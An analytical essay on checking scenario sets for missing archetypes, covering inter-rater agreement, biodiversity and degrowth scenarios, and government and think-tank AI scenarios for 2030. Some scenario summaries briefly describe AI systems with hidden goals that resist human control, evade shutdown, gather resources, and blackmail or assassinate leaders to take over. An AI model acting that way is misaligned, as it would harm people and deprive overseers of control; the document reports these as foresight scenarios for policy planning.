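One person can sort a few scenarios into archetypes in an afternoon. But another reader might put some of them under different headings, and a heading that looks filled may contain only one vague sentence. A check that other people can rely on has six steps:

1. Choose a typology and a level of classification before reading the scenarios closely.
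2. Write down the sorting rules, including what to do with mixed cases and with scenarios that fit nowhere.
3. Have two people sort the scenarios without consulting each other.
4. Mark each family as developed, token or absent. A token family gets only a sentence or a side branch of another story.
5. Ask why each absent family is absent. It may lie outside the study's scope, the team may have judged it implausible and said so, or nobody may have thought of it.
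6. Write the missing scenario, or record the reason for leaving it out.

Readers should practise before the third step. Zuzana Harmáčková's team did so for *Value archetypes in future scenarios*, published in 2025. Every member coded the same training scenarios alone, using a list of detailed questions. The team then compared and discussed the answers, and repeated this until everyone coded in much the same way. The practice scenarios should come from outside the set, or the two readers will have settled some of the hard cases together before they start.

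The coverage of a family is token if nobody could use it to test a plan. If a report on driverless taxis remarks that "a serious accident could of course change public opinion", an official can't tell from this whether the city would need its bus depots back, or how soon. The remark shows that the team thought of a ban, but they still need to write a scenario for that family.

In the fifth step, the IPCC's decision to leave climate policy out of its emissions scenarios would count as scope, and the Norwegian defence experts' dismissal of a full conquest as a stated judgement. Oversight is harder to establish, because a team that never thought of a future won't have written about it. If neither the documents nor the team gives a reason for an omission, it is fairer to label it "unexplained" than "overlooked".

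### Twelve futures for a fishery

Suppose a coastal region has collected 12 published scenarios for its fishing industry in 2050. Two officials, Anna and Ben, sort them separately. Anna's totals for growth, collapse, discipline and transformation are 6, 2, 1 and 3, and Ben's are 5, 2, 2 and 3. The totals look almost the same, but the table shows where each scenario went:

| | Ben: growth | Ben: collapse | Ben: discipline | Ben: transformation | Anna's total |
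|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna: growth** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| **Anna: collapse** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Anna: discipline** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Anna: transformation** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Ben's total** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

They agree on 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 of the 12 scenarios, an observed agreement of 0.75. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. If both had assigned labels at random while keeping the same totals, the probability of both calling a given scenario "growth" would be 6/12 × 5/12 = 30/144. Adding the probabilities for the other three headings gives an expected agreement of (30 + 4 + 2 + 9)/144 = 45/144, or 0.3125.

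Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement the readers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.75 − 0.3125) / (1 − 0.3125) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. With only 12 scenarios, the figure is very uncertain, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.99.

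Kappa can also be respectable even when the readers disagree on what matters most. All three disputes here involve discipline, and the two readers never put the same scenario under that heading. Either reader alone would have reported that the set covers discipline.

Anna and Ben now compare their classifications. In the two scenarios that only Ben called discipline, the government cuts fishing quotas in the 2030s so that stocks can recover, and by 2050 the fleet is catching more than ever. Under their rules, they sort scenarios by the condition at the target date, so Ben moves both to growth.

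In the scenario that only Anna called discipline, the villages permanently close half the bay and go back to small boats. Tourists pay well to visit, and incomes keep rising. Anna was thinking of the fishery, which is permanently limited, while Ben was thinking of the regional economy, which is growing. The set has one discipline scenario if Anna is right and none if Ben is.

The region had chosen to classify scenarios at the level of the fishery, so Anna's label stands. But a family that depends on one disputed scenario is poorly covered. It would be sensible for the region to commission another, perhaps one in which voters ban trawling and accept lower incomes. That would also test its plans harder, because income from tourists would no longer make up for the lost catch.

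The officials should publish the kappa from before their discussion. Two colleagues can usually agree on everything if they talk for long enough, so outsiders can learn little from their final agreement about how clear the rules were.

### Whether starting from archetypes gives a wider set

A team could avoid much of this repair work by writing its scenarios from a list of archetypes, if this does produce a wider range of futures. Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz compared four scenario methods in *Roads Less Travelled* (2009), which later became a chapter of Inayatullah and Milojević's *CLA 2.0* (2015). Their material came from a Carnegie UK Trust project on the future of civil society (such as charities and voluntary groups) in Britain and Ireland up to 2025. They tried two methods at each of two workshops held at The Futures Company, a consultancy.

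| Method | Starting point | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-axis matrix** | Whether institutions work from the top down or the bottom up, and whether people think in terms of "my identity" or "our identity" | 4 |
| **Causal layered analysis** | Common claims about the future, followed by the social causes, worldviews and metaphors beneath them | 3 |
| **Manoa** | Three emerging changes and their combined effects: new forms of spirituality, mass surveillance and much longer healthy lives | 1 |
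| **Archetypes** | A list of six families of images of the future | 5 |

The Manoa method in this table is one that Schultz developed at the Hawaii centre, and it is separate from Dator's four archetypes.

Curry and Schultz report that different methods produced different scenarios, a result they call "unequivocal". The matrix gave four comparable worlds, mostly at the level of the nation state. Filling them in felt like solving a puzzle and produced few sudden insights.

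The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the methods, because nobody ran the same method twice with different people. Two groups filling in the same matrix might have written very different stories. The Manoa exercise also needed newer, less established changes than the others, so it did not start from quite the same material.

Scenarios can also differ without covering a wider range. The five archetype scenarios fall into three of Dator's four families. One is continued growth. Two are forms of discipline: "ideological exclusionism", a hierarchical society held together by law and belief, and "environmental sustainability". The other two, "high technology transformation" and "spiritual transcendence", are forms of transformation. None of the four matrix scenarios has technology remaking society, so the archetypes did widen the range in that respect, although the list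 of archetypes more or less guaranteed it.

The participants skipped the sixth family on the list, collapse, because they were short of time. Even with collapse on the list, a team has to set aside time to consider it.

### Sorting hundreds of scenarios about nature

Biodiversity researchers have used archetypes on a much larger scale. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses the state of nature for governments. Its teams for Africa, the Americas, Asia-Pacific, and Europe and Central Asia all used archetypes to organise the scenarios published about their regions. They started from existing lists of archetypes, which mostly matched the Global Scenario Group's.

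In *Exploring the usefulness of scenario archetypes in science-policy processes* (2019), Sitas, Harmáčková and colleagues surveyed 30 experts involved in this work. The experts found archetypes especially useful for condensing a large and varied literature and explaining it to policymakers. This is plausible, since the European team alone had 436 scenarios to summarise. But the respondents were the people who had done the sorting, and some of them became co-authors of the paper. Sitas and colleagues acknowledge that few if any studies have examined whether scenario archetypes affect decisions.

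The experts complained that teams sometimes had to force a scenario into an archetype it didn't fit, or drop it from the analysis, and had no way to record how well a scenario fitted. In Asia-Pacific, about 65% of the 204 storylines followed no established pattern of development, but the team still grouped them into existing families. A "none of these" category would have kept a record of which storylines didn't fit.

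The regional teams had also hoped to compare their results, but could not. Some had chosen their archetypes before the teams met to coordinate, and the analyses differed in method and depth. This is a good reason to settle on the typology first, even though doing so can feel premature.

The African team sorted 26 storylines into five of the Global Scenario Group's six variants. It left out Breakdown, so it could not tell whether any storylines belonged there. The Americas team presented model results for three pathways, all in the Great Transitions class: global technology, decentralised solutions and changes in consumption. These may well be the right pathways for a government that has already decided to protect nature and wants to know how, but they cover only one class of what could happen to the Americas.

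Some experts thought the archetypes were too conventional and too Western, and suppressed the most inventive parts of local scenarios. They also suggested that future assessments classify more scenarios to find under-represented and missing archetypes. So IPBES had done most of an archetype check by 2019, but had used the results mainly to summarise the literature and left the search for gaps for later.

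### Who designs the scenarios

Harmáčková's team approached the literature from another direction in *Value archetypes in future scenarios*. They coded 257 scenarios for what the people in them value about nature, and let an algorithm find the combinations that came up most often. Five combinations covered 95% of the scenarios:

| Value archetype | What people value | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| **Individualist** | Nature's material benefits to individuals | 184 |
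| **Planned conservation** | Nature's material benefits, and services such as clean water | 133 |
| **Conservationist** | Services such as clean air and water, for individuals | 110 |
| **Fixing for society** | The same kinds of services, for society as a whole | 88 |
| **Pristine ideals** | Nature for its own sake and for society's well-being | 58 |

The numbers add up to more than 257 because one scenario can belong to several of these archetypes.

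The team then looked at who had helped to design each scenario. Experts and academics took part in 32% of them. If a scenario's values were unrelated to who designed it, experts would have helped to design about 19 of the 58 "pristine ideals" scenarios (32%). The team divided the actual number by the expected one, a ratio known as lift. For scenarios that value nature for its own sake, the lift was below 1 for experts and above 1 for governments and community groups.

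The data do not show that academics care little about nature for its own sake. The same group usually writes several scenarios with conflicting values, so no one can infer the designers' own views from any one of them. The "pristine ideals" archetype was also more common in local scenarios, and local projects presumably involve more residents, so the subject of the scenarios could explain part of the pattern.

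Even so, the result gives a team some reason to bring in outsiders for the last step of the check. If the people who left out a family also write the missing scenario, it may share many of the other scenarios' assumptions.

The team also compared its value archetypes with the ones IPBES had been using. Scenarios under the two IPBES headings for sustainability rested on four different combinations of values, so a heading can contain many scenarios and still hide important differences between them. *The role of values in future scenarios* (2023), a review by Harmáčková, Yoshida and colleagues of 460 scenarios and other works about the future, shows the opposite problem, in which different families share similar values. In the bleak families, including Breakdown, people mostly pursue their own wealth and security.

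That may be a realistic view of how people behave when institutions fail, but it mostly excludes a breakdown in which neighbours share food and repair one another's roofs. Dator's optimists about collapse expect roughly that. A government deciding whether to store emergency supplies in one national depot or in thousands of villages would want to consider both kinds of breakdown.

### Climate scenarios in which the economy always grows

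Researchers have criticised climate scenarios for leaving out degrowth, a form of discipline in which rich societies deliberately produce and consume less. The IPCC's special report on limiting warming to 1.5°C includes 222 scenarios that meet the target. The economy grows steadily in all of them, as The New Republic reports, and none includes degrowth.

*1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways* (Keyßer and Lenzen, 2021) compares degrowth scenarios with the IPCC's "archetype scenarios". The archetypes are representative examples taken from existing scenarios, so they can't reveal a kind of scenario that the existing ones lack.

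Emissions equal economic output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. Over 30 years, output that grows by 2% a year rises by 81%, while output that shrinks by 0.5% a year falls by 14%. To reach the same level of emissions, the growing economy would have to emit just under half as much per unit of output as the shrinking one (0.86/1.81).

According to climatechange.ie's summary of the study, warming stays within 1.5°C in a technologically less risky scenario in which world output falls by 0.5% each year. With no growth, technology that improves in line with present trends could keep warming to 2°C.

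Keyßer and Lenzen find that degrowth relies less than the technology-driven pathways on three things that might not work: using far less energy per unit of output, removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, and building renewable energy very quickly. If the world counts on all three and they happen too slowly, it will be too late to prevent the damage to the climate, as an article from the University of Sydney points out.

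These are good reasons to include degrowth in a set of scenarios, but they don't show that it would work. Keyßer and Lenzen used a simplified model of fuel, energy and emissions, which can't be used to work out how a government would pay pensions while the economy shrinks. They accept that political feasibility is still a substantial challenge, and many people would consider that a decisive objection.

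Political difficulty is a less convincing reason for leaving degrowth out when modellers have not applied the same standard to technology. Keyßer and Lenzen describe the IPCC's scenarios as relying on "controversial negative emissions and unprecedented technological change". If modellers accept that, at least one or two of the 222 scenarios could also include degrowth, even if it would be politically unprecedented.

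A statement from the University of Sydney (2021) calls the omission "a significant oversight". The IPCC reviews existing research, so it could hardly have assessed scenarios that nobody had produced. The modelling teams had more choice, but many of their models take economic growth as an input, often from a shared set of assumptions. One decision about those assumptions can exclude a whole family of scenarios from a set of hundreds, even if no individual team rejected that family.

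Jason Hickel and colleagues made a similar case in *Urgent need for post-growth climate mitigation scenarios* (2021), and modellers have since begun to produce such scenarios. In *Downscaling down under* (2024), Jarmo Kikstra and colleagues, including Keyßer, Lenzen and Hickel, used an established type of climate-policy model to run 51 scenarios for Australia. The scenarios ranged from the economy growing 3% a year to it shrinking 5% a year. When output per person stopped growing, Australia needed to expand solar and wind power about 40% less by mid-century than it did with continued growth. These scenarios widen the range, although results for one rich country are limited evidence of how the rest of the world would fare.

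Degrowth scenarios are also easy to misclassify as collapse because economic output falls. They belong under discipline if people chose degrowth and still have working hospitals and courts.

### Whether catastrophe is missing too

Few environmental scenarios describe collapse. Hunt and colleagues found only three Breakdown scenarios among more than 160, and *Value archetypes in future scenarios* also lists Breakdown among the less common types. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that climate researchers had neglected the worst outcomes, including societal collapse and human extinction. They proposed a research programme on how warming might cause mass deaths and how it might combine with other dangers such as war and disease.

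Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that researchers already rely heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, so extreme futures are, if anything, too prominent. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

Both sides could be largely right, because Burgess and colleagues are classifying emissions, while Kemp and colleagues are classifying what happens to people. A scenario can have extreme emissions and still be comfortable for people. For example, one of the five standard social and economic pathways used in climate research combines very heavy use of fossil fuels with the fastest economic growth. In terms of what happens to society, it belongs under continued growth, however hot the planet becomes.

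A check of climate scenarios should therefore record the temperature and the condition of society separately. A scenario with 5°C of warming and a booming economy would not belong under the collapse archetype, but one with 2.5°C of warming, two failed harvests and a war over a river would, without requiring emissions that anyone considers implausible.

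## AI scenario sets from governments and international bodies, sorted by archetype

British departments test their plans against five official AI scenarios, so a kind of scenario missing from that set could affect policy on schools, hospitals and defence all at once. The British set can also be compared with an earlier version. The OECD and the World Economic Forum have published their own AI scenario sets.

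The tables below sort each scenario by its condition in 2030, the target date of all four sets. AI capability counts as continued growth if AI keeps improving at any speed, as transformation if AI matches or beats human experts at nearly all mental work, and as stagnation if AI in 2030 is much the same as when the scenario was written.

### How Britain arrived at five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains the first British set. The Office wrote the scenarios quickly in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit and published them in April 2025. More than 70 experts took part. The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

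Each of the five factors had two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other, much as the Norwegian defence planners did, and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations. That left 13, from which the experts voted for the five they thought diverse and interesting enough. The vote could therefore have excluded a plausible future because the experts found it dull.

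The extremes chosen for each factor also limited which scenarios were possible. The low end of the capability factor was gradual improvement, so none of the 32 combinations could include a complete stop in AI progress.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates job losses from the use of AI, because widespread use need not put people out of work. This brings the number of factors to six, each scored from 1 to 5. Two extremes for each factor would give 64 combinations, but four of the five new scenarios are revisions of old ones. Even the lowest score for capability means that AI is substantially better in 2030 than in June 2026.

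Both sets leave out action by the British government. This rule makes sense for testing British policy, because a department can't easily test a ban in a scenario that already includes one. The rule allows action by other countries. In one of the 2026 scenarios, the United States rations access to its best systems and China has nationalised its AI industry. An agreement between the two to stop training more capable models would also have fit the rule. In a list of limitations, however, the Office states the exclusion more broadly, writing that "government interventions are out of scope of these scenarios".

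### The 2026 set

| Scenario | AI capability | Society | What decides the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | Continued growth, slow | Continued growth | Progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, data and better designs, but AI writes nearly all code. The economy gains little. |
| **Open Frontier** | Continued growth, slow | Continued growth | Conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Cheap models that anyone can download raise productivity considerably. |
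| **Augmented Growth** | Continued growth | Continued growth | AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. |
| **Transformation Economy** | Continued growth | Transformation | Equally capable AI carries out whole projects alone, and only half of the workers it replaces find new jobs. |
| **Take-Off** | Transformation | Transformation | AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks and secretly resists human control. |

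The first two labels are debatable. Someone who counts any marked slowdown as stagnation would put Slow Burn and Open Frontier in that category, and nobody intends either slowdown. But in both scenarios AI runs errands for people, speeds up AI research and beats experts at programming. A department could use Slow Burn to explore what happens if AI improves less than the department hopes, but not what happens if AI stops improving altogether.

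Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy show why society needs its own label. They have the same capability scores and almost identical descriptions of what AI can do. In Augmented Growth, social, legal and practical considerations keep people involved in most work, and a shortage of computing power slows automation. Firms use AI mainly to produce more, and economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s. In Transformation Economy, most firms use AI to replace staff, large companies run with hardly any, and falling wages reduce what people can spend.

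Transformation Economy might count as collapse under the Houston definitions, which include recessions, because unemployment reaches recession levels and growth falls. It would not count as collapse in Dator's sense, because the state, the health service and the companies still function.

#### Restraint in the narratives

Augmented Growth is the scenario closest to the restraint archetype. After several dangerous incidents, Britain's allies agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, and international rules require people to stay involved in most military uses. Compliance is partial, and some governments suspect others of cheating. The standards and rules limit how AI behaves and what people let it do, but AI continues to improve rapidly.

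The public objects to AI in several of the other scenarios. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, and their opposition keeps it out of some hospitals, schools and courts. In Transformation Economy, there are large protests, and AI has become the decisive political issue. Take-Off also has mass protests. Opponents do not come close to stopping or slowing the development of AI in any of the three.

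Slow Burn has the lowest level of AI use that the Office considers plausible for 2030, and people in that scenario still use AI widely. A department therefore cannot use the set to test its plans against a future in which the campaigners win an election and carry out their programme.

#### Collapse and loss of control

Collapse appears only after the scenarios' target date, in a short outlook to 2040 at the end of Take-Off. The outlook warns that AI could disrupt essential infrastructure or, in the most extreme case, threaten humanity's existence. Under the six-step check, this is token coverage because the outlook doesn't describe how the harm unfolds or what would still be working afterwards. Open Frontier contains rogue AI systems that gather resources and evade shutdown, but the economy keeps growing.

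Take-Off covers a family of scenarios that Dator's list tends to hide. In it, the leading AI system acquired goals during training that its developers never noticed. Officials dismissed the warning signs because they were in a race with China, and the system now has significant control over critical systems. People still formally approve the important decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they struggle to understand. This is close to Inversion, one of the six film archetypes.

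### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In the 2023 scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that performs most mental tasks at human level or better.

| Scenario | AI capability | Society | What decides the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unpredictable Advanced AI** | Transformation | Continued growth | Open-source systems get the top score for capability, which the Office defines as an initial AGI. The economy is recovering, although cyber-attacks have begun to damage it. |
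| **AI Disrupts the Workforce** | Continued growth | Continued growth | AI is very good at particular jobs, and the worst losses are confined to some sectors. |
| **AI "Wild West"** | Continued growth | Continued growth | Many moderately capable systems compete. New digital businesses grow despite widespread fraud. |
| **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge** | Transformation | Continued growth | A company launches an apparent AGI, but so far it has caused few net job losses. |
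| **AI Disappoints** | Stagnation | Continued growth, weak | The best systems have barely moved beyond those of 2023, and investors leave for fusion and quantum computing. |

All five scenarios fall under continued growth for society, because they end before the dramatic changes happen or just as they begin. In Knife Edge, people are more prosperous and some work shorter weeks, while experts worry that the new system could escape its safeguards. If the scenario had run to 2035, it might have fallen under transformation or collapse.

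The 2026 set therefore added a family, the transformation of society, which two of its five scenarios describe. Loss of control over AI, which was only a fear in the 2023 set, actually happens in the 2026 set. Augmented Growth is also new. It belongs to a family that was already covered, but it is largely favourable. The Office had deliberately left such futures out in 2023 because most of the experts it consulted thought that reaching them would require government action.

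The clearest loss is AI Disappoints, the stagnation scenario. In it, a financial crisis follows delays to several prominent systems, companies avoid mentioning that their products use AI, and researchers despair because they think more money would solve the remaining problems. Slow Burn replaced it because, in the Office's view, AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". The number of slowdown scenarios rose from one to two, because Open Frontier scores lower for capability than its predecessor, Wild West. But both slowdowns start late and leave AI far more capable than before.

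That revision is reasonable given how far AI had advanced by 2026. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated the length of programming task that the best models could complete about half the time, and it rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A scenario in which AI still struggled with multi-step tasks in 2030 would have looked odd. But progress could still stop at the new, higher level, and the 2026 set has no scenario for that.

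The 2026 set has also lost the combination of highly capable AI and low use. Unpredictable Advanced AI scores 5 for capability but only 2 for use, because the public is nervous and most large organisations hold back. In the 2026 set, the least used AI is also among the least capable. The Office acknowledges that highly capable AI could still see low use if legal, regulatory or cultural barriers remained high. Such a scenario would be a useful test for a hospital plan that assumed patients would accept an AI doctor as soon as one was good enough.

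Refusal on a larger scale appears in the 2023 report as a "wildcard", the Office's word for a radical outcome that is possible but unlikely by 2030. A growing movement of people opts out of services that use AI, giving up savings in time and money for a greater sense of freedom. The entry is only two sentences long, so it is another token mention. The same report notes that public hostility in the 1990s helped keep genetically modified crops less common in Britain than elsewhere, and it mentions the 2023 open letter in which prominent experts called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Office did not develop either this precedent for restraint or this proposal into a scenario.

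### When a department uses only part of the set

A set can also lose families after publication. In a case study in the 2026 report, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own field. The department took high AI capability as a baseline because it considered the important question to be how the health system would deploy advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. It then used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

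This saved effort and probably made the discussions with doctors and regulators more focused. It also removed both scenarios in which progress slows, so the exercise could not test whether the department's plans depended on AI continuing to improve. A hospital trust that trained fewer radiologists in the 2020s because it expected AI to read most scans would want to know how it would manage if AI fell short, and Slow Burn would have been the obvious scenario for exploring that.

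### Capability alone: the OECD set

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, ask the narrower question of how capable the best AI systems could be in 2030. They drew on published research, foresight methods, interviews with nine specialists and projections of past trends. They rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects, where 5 is roughly human level. The table sorts only capability because they did not set out to describe society.

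| Scenario | AI capability | What decides the label | Programming task that AI completes half the time in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress Stalls** | Stagnation | AI closely resembles the best systems of 2025 | 4 hours |
| **Progress Slows** | Continued growth, slow | AI is markedly better, but the easy improvements have run out | 2 days |
| **Progress Continues** | Continued growth | AI improves as much from 2025 to 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025 | 24 days |
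| **Progress Accelerates** | Transformation | AI equals humans at most or all mental abilities | More than a month |

The last column gives the time a human expert would need for the task. The projections start from tasks of about two hours in 2025, and task length had been doubling every seven months. If that continues, it will double about eight times by the middle of 2030, reaching 2 × 2⁸ = 512 hours, or about 21 days counted around the clock, which is close to the published figure.

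In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. The first four take about 43 months and the fifth takes 20 more, so AI reaches between 32 and 64 hours of work by 2030. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling is 10% faster than the last. That allows about 15 doublings, or more than seven years of nonstop work, which the paper reports only as more than a month. Small differences in the assumed rate therefore lead to very large differences by 2030.

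Each scenario also has two variants, in which some abilities develop faster or slower than the rest:

- **Progress Stalls:** AI becomes better at a few narrow tasks such as mathematics, or becomes a simple agent that can check its own work.
- **Progress Slows:** robots improve more than expected, or AI remains poor at dealing with groups of people.
- **Progress Continues:** AI has a weak memory, or is useful only on a computer.
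- **Progress Accelerates:** AI also matches people at physical work, or exceeds the most capable humans at most tasks.

These are variants of other scenarios. Forgetful AI, for example, would matter a lot to a company that wanted a digital employee to learn on the job, but it belongs to the same family as the scenario it came from.

#### Whether anybody chooses the stall

The explanation of Progress Stalls is mainly technical. Larger models stop bringing better results, developers run short of data or computing power, and no new idea replaces the old ones. Hobbs and colleagues add that it could also happen if investment fell sharply, or if public caution or policy stalled development, whether "deliberately or unintentionally" in the case of policy. They make the same point about Progress Slows.

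Regulation and public refusal appear here as possible causes of a stall, unlike in the British sets. But the paper mentions them in only part of one sentence, and its section on why a stall is plausible lists only technical and economic reasons. The historical comparison for the stall is also technical. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster in about 1960 because of drag near the speed of sound. Elsewhere the paper discusses regulation and public opinion as influences whose direction and size are uncertain, and it mentions a data centre in Chile that was on hold until its developers dealt with concerns about water.

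Restraint and stagnation can share a scenario if the reader only wants to know what AI can do in 2030, because capability scores would be the same after a ban on training larger models as after a technical stall. Combining them causes trouble when a government tests a plan, such as a region's subsidy for a large data centre. After a stall, companies would still be putting existing models to new uses, and the region could rent the building to them. After a ban, inspectors might have closed part of the building, and the ban might be lifted or tightened at the next election.

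#### A fair judgement of the OECD set

Dator would not count the four scenarios as alternative futures, because they are lower and higher values of one variable. That is the right design for a study of capability alone, and the range is wide, from no progress at all to superintelligence. It includes the only scenario in the four sets in which AI stops improving. Most of the specialists' expectations for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, but they all thought a wide range was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues say that their scenarios are not exhaustive, and note that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau.

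Even at this level, the range still has no scenario in which AI becomes less capable. That could happen if a war destroyed chip factories and data centres, or if governments ordered companies to withdraw their best models. Both would be extreme, but so is superintelligence by 2030, which the set includes.

The numbers for Progress Stalls are also out of date. The paper's evidence ends in October 2025, and four months later METR's figure of 12 hours was already three times the level at which AI is stuck in 2030 in the scenario. A planner using the scenario now should keep its story but raise the level at which progress stalls. This matters beyond the OECD because the work contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

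### Jobs and skills: the World Economic Forum set

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the two-axis method. One axis is whether AI progress is exponential or incremental. The other is whether most workers have the skills for an economy built around AI. The Forum wrote the scenarios mainly for businesses, working with corporate strategy chiefs and other experts.

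| Scenario | AI capability | Society | What decides the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supercharged Progress** (exponential, skilled) | Continued growth, fast | Transformation | AGI is near but has not arrived. The world economy grows by almost 10% a year, and workers oversee hundreds of digital employees. |
| **The Age of Displacement** (exponential, unskilled) | Continued growth, fast | Transformation | Technology does more than half of all tasks. Productivity soars while unemployment and poverty spread. |
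| **Co-Pilot Economy** (incremental, skilled) | Continued growth, slow | Continued growth | The AI bubble has burst, but people use modest tools well and productivity rises steadily. |
| **Stalled Progress** (incremental, unskilled) | Continued growth, slow | Stagnation | AI keeps improving, but few firms benefit, wages fall and growth is patchy. |

The title of the last scenario, Stalled Progress, is misleading. AI improves steadily in it, although breakthroughs are rare and expensive. The prosperity that people expected from AI stalls. This is the only scenario in the four sets in which society stagnates, and it is plausible because a company can buy an excellent system and still have nobody who knows how to reorganise the work around it.

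AI progress continues at both ends of the AI axis, so none of the scenarios covers a halt. The Forum's earlier set on the future of work had the same limitation. AI keeps improving even in its Co-Pilot Economy scenario, where funding for the most advanced AI companies has dried up.

The Age of Displacement contains the most material on both restraint and collapse. Some governments and industries try to regulate the mass use of AI, but competition makes the restrictions "economically and politically untenable". This is more than a passing mention because it gives a reason for the failure. But it covers every government and industry in one sentence, without specifying which restrictions they tried or how long these lasted.

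Parts of society also break down in this scenario. Welfare systems can't cope, trust in institutions falls, and AI network failures destabilize whole economies. Some businesses let AI make decisions with little or no human supervision. It still counts as transformation because production is rising and a new order is taking shape, with a few enormous companies in charge. A reader who gave more weight to the poverty could reasonably call it a partial collapse.

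Restrictions last longer in Stalled Progress. After AI companies' shares fall, many regulators tighten rules, and governments and businesses adopt AI more selectively. The main obstacles are still missing skills and high costs, so the restraint reflects caution during a disappointment rather than a decision to give up something that works.

The gap affects the advice that the World Economic Forum bases on these scenarios. It recommends several "no-regret" moves to prepare businesses for any scenario, including investment in agentic workflows, in which AI carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. That investment makes sense in the Forum's four scenarios, because in all of them AI keeps improving and companies are allowed to use it. But a bank that had rebuilt its lending department around AI agents would regret that investment if regulators then required a person to make each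 decision. Better records of its own data, which the Forum also recommends, would probably be useful either way.

### The four sets compared

Excluding the OECD's variants, the sets contain 18 scenarios. The table's columns for AI capability and society show how many scenarios have each outcome, and the last two columns show what appears in the narratives.

| Set | Scenarios | AI capability | Society | Restraint | Collapse |
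|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK, 2023** | 5 | 2 growth, 2 transformation, 1 stagnation | 5 growth | Token: some people opt out | Token: experts fear a catastrophe |
| **UK, 2026** | 5 | 4 growth, 1 transformation | 3 growth, 2 transformation | Limits on the use of AI, none that slow its progress | Token: a possibility after 2030 |
| **OECD** | 4 | 2 growth, 1 transformation, 1 stagnation | Not covered | Token: one possible cause of a stall | Absent |
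| **World Economic Forum** | 4 | 4 growth | 2 transformation, 1 growth, 1 stagnation | Token: governments try and fail | Partial: welfare systems and trust break down |

For AI capability, 12 of the 18 scenarios show continued growth, four show transformation and two show stagnation. Counting every marked slowdown as stagnation would raise the stagnation count to five. No scenario ends with AI capability restrained, or lower in 2030 than at the start. Of the 14 scenarios that describe society, nine show continued growth, four show transformation and one shows stagnation. None shows collapse or discipline.

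The sets differ most in what goes wrong. In the British set of 2026, people can lose control of AI, whereas the Forum's focuses more on workers who can't adapt and companies that become too powerful. The OECD's covers none of these dangers but takes a halt in progress more seriously than the others. A department that used all three current sets would therefore cover a much wider range than one that used only its own government's, but it would still have to write the scenario in which a ban succeeds.

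## AI scenario sets from research groups and individual authors, sorted by archetype

None of the four official sets has a scenario that ends with AI held back or society in ruins. This was partly deliberate in the British sets, because the Government Office for Science leaves out policy interventions. Research groups and individual authors have more freedom, and several have written about treaties, wars and extinction.

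The tables below use the same labels as before. These stories end at different dates, mostly between 2028 and 2040, so each label describes the situation when the story ends. "No outcome" means the story stops too early to show the result.

### Ten endings from one think tank

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It contains five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control its development.

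| Scenario and ending | AI capability | Society | What decides the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plateau: A Bright Winter** (2029) | Stagnation | Continued growth | A huge training run brings only modest gains, and investors leave. People treat AI as just another tool. |
| **Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem** (2029) | Continued growth | Continued growth, under strain | Hackers strip the safeguards from a free model, and ransomware hits shops and city governments. |
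| **Big AI: The Agent Economy** (2029) | Continued growth | Transformation | AI agents do about 40% of all mental work in the American economy. |
| **Big AI: Silicon Blackmail** (2029) | Continued growth, slow | Continued growth | Three companies threaten to withdraw their services from places that try to regulate them. |
| **Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia** (2032) | Transformation, under a rising limit | Transformation | A treaty caps how capable AI may be, and its members raise the cap. World output grows by 7% a year. |
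| **Diplomacy: Unstable Pause** (2031) | Transformation | Continued growth | The United States and China restrict public releases but not research. AI matches specialist scientists in most fields. |
| **Arms Race: Hot War** (2028) | No outcome | No outcome | The two countries attack each other's data centres, and the story stops at a nuclear threat. |
| **Arms Race: Multipolar World** (2029) | Restraint, partial | Discipline | A truce pauses some military AI, and governments sharply restrict commercial uses. |
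| **Take-off: The Cognitive Revolution** (2032) | Transformation | Transformation | AI runs an economy that people can't understand but that makes them healthier and richer. |
| **Take-off: Loss of Control** (2032, with an epilogue to 2196) | Transformation | Transformation, with AI in control | AI systems assassinate or blackmail leaders, then build a successor that rules the world. |

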